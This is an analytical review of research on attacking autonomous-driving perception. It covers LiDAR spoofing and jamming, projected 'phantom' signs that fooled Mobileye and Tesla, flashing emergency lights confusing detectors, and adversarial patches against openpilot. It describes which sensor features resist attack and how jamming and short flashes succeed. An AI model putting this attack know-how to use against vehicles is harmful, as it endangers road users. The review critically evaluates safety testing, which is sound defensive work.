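First-generation LiDARs use separately assembled parts. Newer ones put the main components on a chip, which makes more complex signal processing affordable.

| Sensor | Generation, year | Feature that hinders spoofing | Points injected | Points removed by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | First, 2016 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 (78%) |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | First, 2017 | Fires 2 lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 (72%) |
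| Velodyne VLS-128 | First, 2017 | Fires 8 lasers at once | Not reported | Not reported |
| Leddar Pixell | New, 2019 | Random timing | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ouster OS1-32 | New, 2019 | Random timing | 28 | 28 (44%) |
| Intel L515 | New, 2019 | Random timing | 321 | 206,000 (91%) |
| Livox Horizon | New, 2020 | Random timing | 19,182 | 19,200 (80%) |
| Hesai XT32 | New, 2020 | Coded pulses | 113 | 113 (2%) |
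| Robosense Helios | New, 2021 | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 (25%) |

The percentages are shares of the points within the angle that the attack reached.

The researchers chose popular models and covered as many as their budget and the suppliers allowed. They had no sensors that use 1550-nanometre light, such as Luminar's, and could not buy the LiDAR that Waymo keeps for its own robotaxis. They do not say how many cars carry each of the nine sensors. At least one sensor, the L515, is an odd choice for a study of driving, because its nine-metre range is shorter than the braking distance from 30 mph.

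### Random timing and coded pulses

A LiDAR measures distance by timing echoes, so an error of ten nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. An attacker who can predict when the sensor will fire can time a false echo to appear at a chosen distance. If the sensor fires at random times, the false points scatter instead of forming the shape the attacker intended. Firing several lasers at once also distorts the shape. On the VLP-32c, for example, false points always came in pairs at the same distance.

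With pulse coding, which the paper calls fingerprinting, the XT32 appears to send its pulses in pairs and accept an echo only if the gap between the two pulses matches. Manufacturers introduced both pulse coding and the previous feature to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and security was a side effect.

Neither feature necessarily protects against an attacker who only wants to destroy data. Sato and colleagues developed a jamming attack that floods the sensor with pulses and scatters the genuine points at random. The attacker doesn't need to know the sensor's timing, and the attack removed thousands of points from most of the sensors with random timing. It removed only 113 points from the XT32, where few of the attacker's pulses matched the code.

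The table is a poor guide to which sensor is safest. The OS1-32 lost only 28 points, but the team could not buy a strong enough laser at the sensor's wavelength and used one with a different wavelength, so the result reflects the limits of their equipment. The Helios looks fairly robust, with a removal rate of 25%, but its field of view is unusually tall and the laser could not cover all of it. In the middle of the view, where cars and pedestrians appear, the removal rate was similar to that of other sensors.

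### From points to missed objects

To measure model-level success, the researchers built a mathematical model of each attack from their measurements and applied it to driving data with a car 0 to 14 metres ahead. An appearing attack counted as successful if the detector found a car anywhere in the area the fake car occupied. With the VLP-16, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases on five detectors trained on the same dataset. With the sensors that use random timing, the average success rate for each detector was between 16% and 34%.

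That looks like a good defence until the training data change. The researchers tested one detector design, PointPillars, in five versions:

| Training data | Fake car detected, average over sensors with random timing |
|---|---|
| Apollo's own | 10% |
| Waymo | 16% |
| KITTI | 30% |
| Lyft | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% |

The detector versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data can recognise a car from as few as ten points. This makes them easy to fool with a fake car, but it is harder to hide a real car from them because a few surviving points are enough. The versions trained on Waymo and Apollo data have the opposite weakness. A laboratory that used only one detector could therefore call the sensor safe or unsafe, depending on the detector.

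The simulated timing errors also seem about twice as large as they should be. The Helios's firing times vary by about five nanoseconds, which the paper's formula converts to 0.75 metres, but the simulation used 1.5 metres. The other four sensors show the same discrepancy. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear because more scatter did not always lower the success rate.

In a physical test of a hiding attack, jamming made Apollo's detector miss five real cars in all 100 frames. In the simulations, coding as strong as the XT32's reduced the success of hiding attacks by 63% on average, but reduced the success of appearing attacks by only 3%. Jamming the XT32 still hid the car in up to 32% of cases.

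### From missed objects to collisions

The researchers then simulated the hiding attacks in Apollo, with a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary sedan. They varied how far away the car was when the attack began and did ten runs at each distance. They ran these simulations for only four of the nine sensors.

| Sensor under jamming | Collisions, attack from 10 m | From 15 m | From 17 m | From 18, 19 or 20 m |
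|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | 0/10 | 6/10 | 8/10 | 30/30 |
| VLP-32c | 1/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 | 30/30 |
| Helios | 0/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 | 30/30 |
| XT32 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |

The Helios lost a much smaller share of its points than the VLP-16, yet cars using the two sensors crashed about equally often. With the XT32, the detector sometimes missed the sedan but the car never hit it, probably because the tracker kept following the sedan between detections. With no collisions in 30 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 10%.

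*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of removal attacks, gives more detail on how missing points lead to bad driving. Its attack exploits the fact that LiDARs and driving software discard points very close to the sensor. A strong false echo in that zone replaces the genuine one, and the system then discards the false one. The attack requires predictable timing, so it works on the VLP-16 but not on the newer sensors in the nine-sensor study.

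The angle of view the attack had to blank out depended on the detector. Hiding a pedestrian took 2° with PointPillars, 3° with Apollo and 8° with Autoware, while hiding a vehicle took 6°, 15° and 23° respectively. The attack also worked on three systems that combine camera and LiDAR. Autoware's fusion, which requires the two sensors' detections to overlap, found 63% of pedestrians without the attack and none once the attack covered 6°.

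Cao and colleagues also ran the attack in a simulator, where Apollo drove at up to 32 km/h towards a pedestrian or a stopped car. With the obstacle hidden, Apollo accelerated when it should have slowed down. Hiding the obstacle for 40% of the drive could be enough to cause a collision. Apollo avoids a collision only if the obstacle reappears outside the car's braking distance, which is *v*² / 2*a* for speed *v* and deceleration *a*. At 32 km/h with hard braking, that is about seven metres.

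These simulations assumed that the attack removed every point in the chosen region. They also applied measurements from the 16-laser VLP-16 to a simulated 64-laser sensor. They are better evidence of what Apollo does when an object disappears than of how reliably a roadside laser could make it disappear.

### Tests on a moving vehicle

Cao and colleagues also mounted the VLP-16 on a real car and drove it towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of cases, their headline success rate, and removed every point in 83.6%. Both are sensor-level results, although the car was moving.

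Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported tests at up to 60 km/h in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025). A person drove the car along a private road towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. Attack equipment beside the road began tracking the car from about 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each speed and counted how often a detector missed the pedestrian.

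The researchers tested two newer sensors, the Livox Horizon, which uses random timing, and the Hesai AT128, which uses coded pulses. For the AT128, they redesigned the jamming attack to concentrate on the part of the scan containing the target. The table compares the attack success rates at 60 km/h with the rates at which the detectors missed the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
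|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Horizon test, the detector would almost always have seen the pedestrian at 20 to 50 metres without the attack, but the attack hid the pedestrian in nearly every frame. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack. At 60 km/h, its success rate stayed above 95% down to 20 metres, which the paper gives as the braking distance from that speed, excluding reaction time.

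The 50% success rate against the AT128 shows no effect at 20 to 30 metres, because the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack. The attack had its clearest effect beyond 50 metres, where it hid a pedestrian whom the detector otherwise found in every frame. A car braking gently, at 3.4 m/s², needs about 41 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so losing detections beyond 50 metres could still matter.

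No driving software controlled the car in these runs. To test the attacks on a vehicle that drove itself, Sato and colleagues used a small test vehicle running Autoware.AI with a VLP-32c, a first-generation sensor from 2017. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under jamming, it hit the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h, a limit the researchers set to avoid damage. In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

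The crash is a vehicle-level success on real hardware, but the paper does not report how many runs were made, so there is no crash rate. The low speed did not make every part of the attack easier. A car travelling at 5 km/h can stop within a third of a metre, so the obstacle had to stay hidden almost until impact. The 60 km/h result and the crash came from different sensors and different detectors. The attack could plausibly make a self-driving car crash at 60 km/h, but nobody has tested this.

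### What a sensor result says about a car

If jamming removes a pedestrian from a LiDAR's point cloud in a bench test, a car that relies on the same sensor has a real weakness. Better driving software may not be able to recover the lost data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes a jammed point cloud as nearly random noise, with too little structure left to reconstruct the scene from the points alone. A second LiDAR may not help either, because manufacturers tend to avoid overlapping scans that would interfere with each other.

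The car's reaction is much less certain. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists conditions for a removal attack to end in a collision, including that the attack is sustained and that LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion. A car might also recognise the noise, which rarely occurs naturally, and slow down. The attack would then fail to cause a collision but might still stop traffic. Bench tests cannot show whether a given production vehicle would collide or slow down.

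As with the stop signs, a sensor that resists one attack in a bench test can still be vulnerable to a later one. In the nine-sensor study, the XT32 lost 2% of its points, and no simulated collisions resulted. The redesigned attack removed 96% of the sensor's points in the targeted region, and in an outdoor test it hid a parked car from Apollo's detector 98% of the time.

The same caution applies to newer defences. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a LiDAR chip that codes the strength and timing of its pulses, and reports that this protects 73% of the point cloud under attack. Whether a car would still detect a pedestrian depends on where the unprotected 27% of points are and which detector the car uses.

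Recent work mostly addresses other questions. *ATLAS* (2026) simulates injection and removal on a large scale to compare perception models, which avoids the cost of buying sensors but relies on assumptions about what attackers can do to them. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attack the software that estimates the vehicle's position from LiDAR data. They measure success by how far the estimate drifts, a failure that a test counting only missed objects could overlook.

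No later study appears to have repeated the comparison across a similar range of sensors. Before publishing the moving-vehicle results, Sato and colleagues warned companies that use LiDAR in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. They note that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures, which an outsider with a purchased sensor cannot test.

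## Aftermarket driver-assistance devices as stand-ins for cars

Testers who cannot afford a car can buy a driver-assistance device that fits on the windscreen and uses a camera to warn the driver about lane departures, imminent collisions or speed limits. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel have used these devices in two lines of work. In the earlier one, they fooled a Mobileye device with projected road signs, then used projections to make a Tesla brake. In the later one, called PaniCar, they filmed a vehicle with flashing emergency lights and found that detection software sometimes missed it. PaniCar set out to explain real Tesla crashes, but it did not test any car's driving software.

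### Choosing a hazard from crash reports

Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, wanted to know why Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented incidents. The first 11 crashes, between January 2018 and July 2021, injured 17 people and killed one, according to The Conversation's *Why Tesla’s Autopilot crashes spurred the feds to investigate driver-assist technologies*. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in August 2021 and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The investigation led to a large recall of Autopilot software. Feldman and colleagues accept that distraction was a primary cause, but they also wanted a technical explanation of why the system failed to react, which neither NHTSA nor the industry had published.

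A hazard chosen from accident records is known to exist outside the laboratory, but the records don't show which feature of the scene contributed to the crashes. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, explained their reasoning in *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, a WIRED article reposted by Cyber@BGU, the university's security group. He argued that because ambulances, police cars and fire engines differ in shape and size, the type of vehicle could not be the cause, but the lights might be.

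The vehicles were also all stationary. NHTSA had grouped these crashes because they happened at emergency scenes, so flashing lights would be common among them even if the lights played no part. To show that the lights mattered, someone would have to compare how often Autopilot hits stopped vehicles per encounter, with and without flashing lights.

### Seven products used as cameras

The PaniCar paper lists seven commercial driver-assistance systems. Five are dashcams sold under the names HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. The other two are a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a system from an unnamed "manufacturer C". The paper puts the dashcams at Level 1, but the functions it lists for them only detect and warn, which would make them Level 0. The HP model offers only a lane departure warning.

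The researchers used these products, along with a Samsung phone, to film a car with flashing lights on its roof, then ran the videos through four public detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN). They did not test the products' own software or report whether any dashcam gave a collision warning. The Tesla contributed only video from its front camera, which they also ran through public detectors.

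The main measure was the detector's confidence that a car was present. On the Tesla's footage, confidence stayed above 0.9 for 15 seconds with the lights off. When the lights came on, it began to fluctuate.

| Footage with lights flashing | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3, 15 seconds | YOLOv9, SSD, Faster R-CNN | Confidence dipped below 0.4 |
| Tesla Model 3, one selected frame | SSD | 0.03, compared with 0.98 in a frame with the lights off |
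| Phone at 5 metres, darkness | Faster R-CNN | Lowest confidence 0.59 |
| Phone at 5 metres, bright daylight | Faster R-CNN | Lowest confidence 0.95 |
| AZDOME dashcam, blue lights | Faster R-CNN | Confidence of at least 0.9 in 90% of frames |
| AZDOME dashcam, red and blue lights | Faster R-CNN | Confidence below 0.4 in 20% of frames |

The system misses a car only if the detector's confidence falls below the threshold for accepting a detection. With a threshold of 0.5, it would still detect a car at a confidence of 0.59 but miss it at 0.03. The most striking figures, 0.98 and 0.03, come from two individual frames. The dashcam results are more informative because they count frames over whole videos, and they show that the choice of lights matters. The blue set barely affected Faster R-CNN, but with the red and blue set, a system using a threshold of 0.4 would have missed the car in a fifth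 of frames.

There is good evidence that the lights caused the fluctuation. In footage of the blue lights, the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and this rhythm was absent with the lights off. A light sensor pointed at the same type of lights in the laboratory picked up the same frequency.

The evidence that a driving system would lose track of the vehicle is weaker. If the red and blue lights also produced 1.3 dips per second, and the detector missed the car for 20% of each 0.77-second cycle, each gap would last about 0.15 seconds. That is four frames on the AZDOME camera, too few for Apollo's tracker to drop the car. A pattern with longer gaps could still make the tracker drop it.

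Feldman and colleagues tried three trackers on one AZDOME video and concluded that tracking does not compensate for the missed detections. However, they plotted the result as a confidence score, which can fall even when the track is not lost. The number and length of lost tracks would have shown this more directly.

The test distances also limit what the study shows about crashes. Most of the additional tests took place at five metres, and the farthest at 30 metres. A car travelling at 60 mph needs about 60 metres to stop even with hard braking, so an Autopilot car at that speed would have to recognise the parked vehicle from farther away than these tests covered.

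### Does PaniCar explain the Tesla crashes?

PaniCar shows that flashing lights can make some public detectors miss a car. This may have caused the crashes, but the paper does not show that it did. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detectors or to the video and logs from the crashes, and they couldn't explain why the radar had not prevented the collisions.

The researchers' own fix gives a reason to doubt that the result applies to Tesla. The public version of Faster R-CNN was trained on COCO, a general image collection. The researchers trained it further on night-time road scenes with artificial flashes added, then tested it on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. The share of detections with confidence above 0.5 rose from 71% to 91%, with no change to the detector's design. Adding a network that removes glare before detection raised it to 95%. A manufacturer that had trained its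 detector on enough emergency vehicles at night might therefore have avoided much of the problem.

The researchers have been inconsistent about how far their claim goes. In the WIRED article, Nassi said, "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles". On the project page for an earlier version of the study, which used only the five dashcams, Feldman, Shams and colleagues also answer the question with "We do not know". Yet in the abstract on that page, they state that the phenomenon causes autonomous vehicles to crash near emergency vehicles.

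Some press coverage did not distinguish aftermarket devices from the systems built into cars. The Autopian's *Flashing Lights Can Also Cause Cars To Have ‘Digital Epileptic Seizures’* reported that the researchers had found the problem in cars with systems like Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, but the version of the study it described had tested neither.

NHTSA's response makes the hypothesis more plausible. The agency told the researchers it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" when emergency lights were flashing in the driving path. But it didn't name the systems or say that the lights were responsible.

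A simple test on a Tesla would have been more informative than tests on additional dashcams. The researchers could have parked the Model 3 behind the car with the flashing lights and checked whether its dashboard still showed a vehicle ahead. They could then have used a closed track to compare how often Autopilot braked for a soft dummy vehicle with the lights on and off. A clear difference would show that the weakness exists in a car as sold, though it would not prove what happened in any of the 16 crashes.

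### From a false speed limit to a braking Tesla

The group's earlier work did test how commercial products themselves reacted. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) used a drone carrying a projector to show false traffic signs to a Mobileye device in a moving car. A later version of the study, *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues), identifies the device as the Mobileye 630 PRO, which has a windscreen camera and a small display for the driver but cannot steer or brake. The researchers counted a drive as a success if the device recognised the false sign, so this was an appearing attack with function-level success.

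In tests with a projection screen, a Renault Captur approached the projected signs at about 25 km/h. The device accepted signs in the wrong colours but rejected all seven signs with the wrong shape. It also recognised a sign that appeared for only a tenth of a second. In the drone demonstration, the device displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a city street where the real limit was 30 km/h.

The researchers also projected 21 unusual speed limits. Their table shows that the device ignored 15 of them, displayed five correctly and misread the other five, for example showing 60 for a projected 69 and 110 for a projected 190. The device was therefore more selective than the paper suggests when it concludes that the device does not ignore such signs.

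*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), presented at CCS, extended the work to the Tesla Model X. The researchers use "phantom" for an image with no depth that a driving system treats as a real object. They tested two generations of Tesla's driving computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3, and across this line of work they recorded quite different kinds of success:

| Test subject | False input | Recorded effect | Level |
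|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO | Speed limit sign projected from a drone | Display showed 90 km/h instead of 30 | Function |
| Tesla Model X | Stop sign flashed on a screen 2 metres ahead | Car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds | Function |
| Tesla Model X, HW 2.5 | Pedestrian projected on a closed road | Car slowed from 18 to 14 mph | Vehicle |
| Tesla Model X | Lane markings projected on the road | Car steered towards the oncoming lane until the driver took over | Vehicle |
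| Tesla Model X, HW 3 | Stop sign inserted in a video advertisement | Car stopped in the road | Vehicle |

These driving results are much stronger evidence about cars than PaniCar's, because Tesla's own software received the false input and controlled the response. They also show that the car acted on the camera's detection even though its depth sensors detected no matching object. But they are demonstrations and do not give a success rate for braking or steering. Slowing by 4 mph is also a milder effect than the stop reported for the pedestrian test in *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, another WIRED article reposted by Cyber@BGU.

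*Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes how Autopilot approached a 42-inch television standing on a campus road and stopped after a stop sign appeared for half a second in the advertisement on screen. It does not describe a run with the unaltered advertisement. The car's dashboard registered the sign, which makes the sign the likely cause, but a control run would have ruled out a reaction to the television itself.

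### Is it a flaw to read a projected sign?

Mobileye argued in 2019 that its device had worked correctly. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, senior executives said on a call that the system had seen an image of a street sign, and that was good enough. The well-known wording, "no exploit here, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", is the reporter's summary of the company's position and may not be an exact quotation, although Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* later printed almost the same words as something Mobileye had told the researchers.

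Mobileye has a reasonable case. The device is designed to read signs and cannot check who put them up. If someone placed a convincing metal 90 km/h sign by the road, human drivers might obey it too. Making the device ignore luminous signs would also be dangerous, because many motorways display temporary limits on illuminated panels. And the 630 PRO only informs the driver, who can disregard a limit that makes no sense.

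But the function is meant to show drivers which limit applies. A driver who sees 90 on the display in a 30 km/h street gets false information, even if the device read the image accurately. The argument that the device read the image correctly fails completely for the projected 190, which it displayed as 110.

Mobileye also defined spoofing narrowly, as an input that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack. A person in the Captur could easily have dismissed a sign projected on a wall for several seconds. Many people would not notice one that appeared for a tenth of a second, so a flash that short seems to meet Mobileye's definition.

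The company also told Ars Technica that the same image recognition would be sufficient in semi-autonomous cars, where other inputs such as GPS could correct false signs. A car that checks signs against a map might well reject a sudden 90 km/h limit on a city street, but a test of the 630 PRO can't show whether a particular car does.

Tesla's replies have varied. In the first round of tests, it declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's internal configuration to switch on an experimental stop sign function. That was a fair objection to the stop sign result, since the car was no longer configured as sold, and the researchers left that demonstration out of their first paper. They told Threatpost that the change had not affected the braking for the pedestrian or the steering towards the oncoming lane.

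Later in 2020, Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot was only for attentive drivers who were ready to take over. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Cyber@BGU, makes a similar point about the lane test, in which the driver braked and regained control. Tesla's reply concerns who must prevent an accident. It doesn't show that the car was right to follow projected lines, and an attentive driver cannot undo braking that has already surprised the driver behind.

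Tesla responded to PaniCar by saying that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security problems. That description fits a projected pedestrian, but a fire engine with its lights on is part of ordinary traffic. The programme's scope also has no bearing on whether the car is safe.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues partly agree with the manufacturers. They write on the project's web page that phantoms "are definitely not bugs", meaning that a programmer could not remove them with a simple patch. They say phantoms work because detectors are not trained to distinguish real objects from pictures of them. Their countermeasure, which examines a sign's lighting, surface, surroundings and apparent depth, caught 99.4% of phantoms in their test data without rejecting a real sign. This shows that a camera-based system need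 not accept every image of a sign, although the result comes from the researchers' own recordings.

Tesla may have had good reason to let the camera alone trigger the brakes. Nassi told WIRED that a car would probably have some accidents if it ignored every object its other sensors had not confirmed. A phantom that makes a car brake counts as a vehicle-level success whether or not the car's designers accepted the risk.

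### When a device can stand in for a car

A result from a device can apply directly to a car only if the two have the same chip, software, sensors and reaction. A shared chip is weak evidence that the rest matches, because one chip can run many versions of the software. A shared brand is even weaker evidence. Threatpost described the 630 PRO as a Level 2 system used in cars such as the Mazda 3, but the product the researchers tested was a Level 0 accessory.

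A device's software matches a car's only if both use the same trained model, the same threshold and the same rules for what happens after a detection. Faster R-CNN improved after extra training, so two systems with the same architecture can perform differently if they were trained differently. Sign attacks that worked on public models mostly failed on four production vehicles, so an attack that works on a stand-in may not work on a car.

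The choice of camera can affect the results. In PaniCar's tests with the phone, slower shutter speeds made the confidence swings larger and higher light sensitivity settings made them smaller. A dashcam that exposes images differently from a car's camera could therefore exaggerate or hide the problem. Using the Tesla's own camera removed part of this uncertainty, but the recorded video may still differ from the data that Tesla's software receives.

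Even a simple measurement from the Mobileye device is hard to apply to a Tesla. WIRED reported that a phantom lasting an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye, while one lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla. These figures don't establish a threefold difference, because the Tesla figure is the duration at which the attack always worked, and a shorter flash may sometimes work too. The researchers' web page reports that a Tesla stopped for a sign lasting 125 milliseconds, which is also an eighth of a second.

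A car's reaction is the hardest part for an aftermarket device to match. A false speed limit on the 630 PRO's display doesn't show whether a car using the same reading would change its speed. The result is valid for people who own the device, and it is a good reason to try the attack on a car, as the researchers did when they moved from the Mobileye to the Tesla.

*bAdvertisement* (2022), a later study by the same group, hid road signs in printed advertisements and showed that the 630 PRO accepted them as real. This attack needs no projector or hacked screen, but the study still demonstrated it on a device that can only inform the driver. If the device had rejected the advertisements, that would not have shown that cars with other cameras and software would also reject them.

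## Patches against openpilot when emergency braking and the driver can step in

Openpilot also runs on a device that owners add to their cars, but unlike the Mobileye 630 PRO it steers, accelerates and brakes. A test of openpilot can therefore end in a crash. The car may have its own automatic emergency braking, and the driver is supposed to be watching, so the tester has to decide whether to include these safeguards. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated attacks on openpilot with different combinations of them. One attack caused an accident in every run or in none, depending on which safeguards were on.

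### A product with open code

Researchers can read openpilot's software, alter it and run it in a simulator. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, describe openpilot as the only open-source Level 2 system in production. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) had said the same of its lane centering in *Dirty Road Can Attack*. Chen and colleagues report that openpilot has more than 10,000 users. Comma.ai's page *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles* listed the device at $999 in February 2026.

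In both of these earlier studies, the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether Tesla's Autopilot or GM's system has the same weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues argue that openpilot is representative enough for their results to generalise. That is a good reason to test the other systems, but as with the aftermarket devices, the results could differ despite a similar design, because another maker's software may brake harder or rely more on radar.

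A result for openpilot on one car may not hold on another. Openpilot replaces the car's lane departure warning with its own but should leave the car's emergency braking in place, according to openpilot's *Integration with Stock Features*. The roadmap of opendbc, comma.ai's software for communicating with cars, lists automatic emergency braking only as a longer-term goal. Cars running openpilot therefore rely on the manufacturer's emergency braking, such as Toyota's or Honda's. According to Zhou and colleagues, some cars lose emergency braking entirely when openpilot is installed.

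### Attacks reduced to their effects

Chen and colleagues modelled a patch on the back of the vehicle ahead, which makes that vehicle seem farther away, and a patch on the road, which bends the path openpilot wants to follow. They wrote the resulting errors directly into the perception model's output instead of showing the patches to a camera, and based the error sizes on the two earlier studies. The distance attack added 10 metres to the perceived gap once the vehicle ahead was within 80 metres, and 38 metres once it was within 20. The lane attack changed the curvature of the path by 3% while the car drove over the patch. A third set of runs combined both attacks.

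The study therefore assumes that the patch fools openpilot every time. This is a sensible way to examine what happens afterward, but the accident rates don't measure how often a printed patch would work.

The researchers connected openpilot to MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator. The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph, starting 60 or 230 metres behind it, in six scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens ahead | Accidents without an attack |
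|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicle holds 30 mph | 0 of 20 |
| 2 | Vehicle speeds up from 30 to 40 mph | 0 of 20 |
| 3 | Vehicle slows from 40 to 30 mph | 1 of 20 |
| 4 | Vehicle brakes suddenly from 30 mph to a stop | 10 of 20 |
| 5 | Another vehicle cuts in | 1 of 20 |
| 6 | The nearer of two vehicles changes lane | 0 of 20 |

An accident meant hitting the vehicle ahead, leaving the lane or hitting a vehicle alongside. Without an attack, openpilot had 12 accidents in 120 runs, nearly all of them when the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. Comma.ai warns on its *Limitations* page that openpilot may not stop in time in that situation. With an attack and no safeguards, all 120 runs for each type of attack ended in an accident, raising the accident rate from 10% to 100%. In the sudden-stop scenario, however, half of the runs might have ended in an accident even without an attack.

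### What each safeguard prevented

The simulated emergency brake divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision. As that time runs down, it first warns the driver, then brakes at 90%, 95% and 100% of full force. One version of the brake gets the true gap from its own sensor, while the other receives the same corrupted data as openpilot.

The command limits copy those in openpilot's firmware, which cap acceleration at 2 m/s² and braking at 3.5 m/s². The simulated driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. The driver brakes after a collision warning, unexpected acceleration or an unsafe following distance, and steers back after a lane departure warning or when the car comes within half a metre of a lane line. The lane departure warning has no separate result because it can prevent an accident only by prompting the driver to act.

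| Safeguards switched on | Distance attack: accidents prevented | Lane attack: accidents prevented | Both attacks: accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Emergency brake, corrupted data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency brake, own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, limits and brake with corrupted data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
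| Driver, limits and brake with own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Backup controller using machine learning | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

The paper's accident and prevention rates for the distance attack add up to only 92% when only the driver can step in. The collision rate of 51.17% is probably a misprint for 59.17%, which would bring the total to 100%.

How well the backup controller performs depends on which accidents are counted. Under the distance attack, it cut collisions with the vehicle ahead from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside in 65.8% of runs. A tester who counted only collisions with the vehicle ahead would have rated the controller almost as highly as the emergency brake with its own sensor.

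Slippery roads also weakened the safeguards. With the driver able to step in, the limits active and emergency braking relying on corrupted data, cutting road friction by 75% reduced the share of lane accidents prevented from 47% to 18%.

### Why the brake scored 100%

In the distance attack, emergency braking alone prevented all accidents when it used its own sensor, but only 19% when it used the same corrupted data as openpilot, because both then overestimated the gap.

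A comparison by Zhou and colleagues supports this explanation. They tested one attack that worked through the camera and another that changed openpilot's acceleration commands directly. With a simulated driver but no emergency braking, the camera attack caused crashes in 82.6% of runs and the command attack in 81.9%. When they added an emergency brake that shared openpilot's camera, the camera attack still caused crashes in 82.6% of runs, but the command attack, which left the camera images intact, did so in only 20.3%.

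The score of 100% is also largely due to the design of the simulated brake. If the car is doing 50 mph and the vehicle ahead 30 mph, the paper's formula applies 90% brake force when the gap falls to about 53 metres. Braking at 6 m/s², the car would close only about seven metres of that gap before matching the other vehicle's speed. A brake that starts this early and receives the exact distance should prevent almost any rear-end collision. On a real road, it would also brake hard in many situations where the driver was about to slow down or change lane.

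Zhou and colleagues tested a brake of nearly the same design, with an independent camera, and it prevented only 51.3% of 1,000 crashes even with help from the simulated driver and command limits. They explain that their attack changed the car's speed gradually, so the brake activated too late. Their tests also used an older version of openpilot, another simulator and a speed of 60 mph. The formulas in the two papers don't account for such a large gap, so the 100% result probably depends on details of the simulation.

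Sato and colleagues installed openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry, placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane and fed the effects of a lane attack into the software at 28 mph. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The researchers never saw the Camry's emergency braking activate. Its collision warning sounded in five of the attack runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. According to the owner's manual, the brake activates only when a collision is extremely likely, which avoids false alarms but leaves little time.

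Zhou and colleagues tested a Lexus running openpilot with a dummy car built from plastic pipe, with a picture of a car's rear attached. With altered camera images, the Lexus hit the dummy even though the Lexus's emergency braking was on. But cardboard and plastic reflect radar weakly, so neither test shows that emergency braking would have failed to respond to a real car.

### Accidents prevented by luck

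The emergency brake also prevented about 40% of accidents in the lane attack, although it cannot steer. Chen and colleagues explain that openpilot accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brake, and the car stopped before it left the lane. This worked only because all six scenarios had a vehicle ahead. Sato and colleagues designed their attack for situations with at least five to nine seconds of clear road ahead, where the brake would have nothing to react to.

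The score is accurate for these scenarios, since the car stayed in its lane. But saying that emergency braking protects against lane attacks would mislead anyone who drives on a quiet road.

### When safeguards get in each other's way

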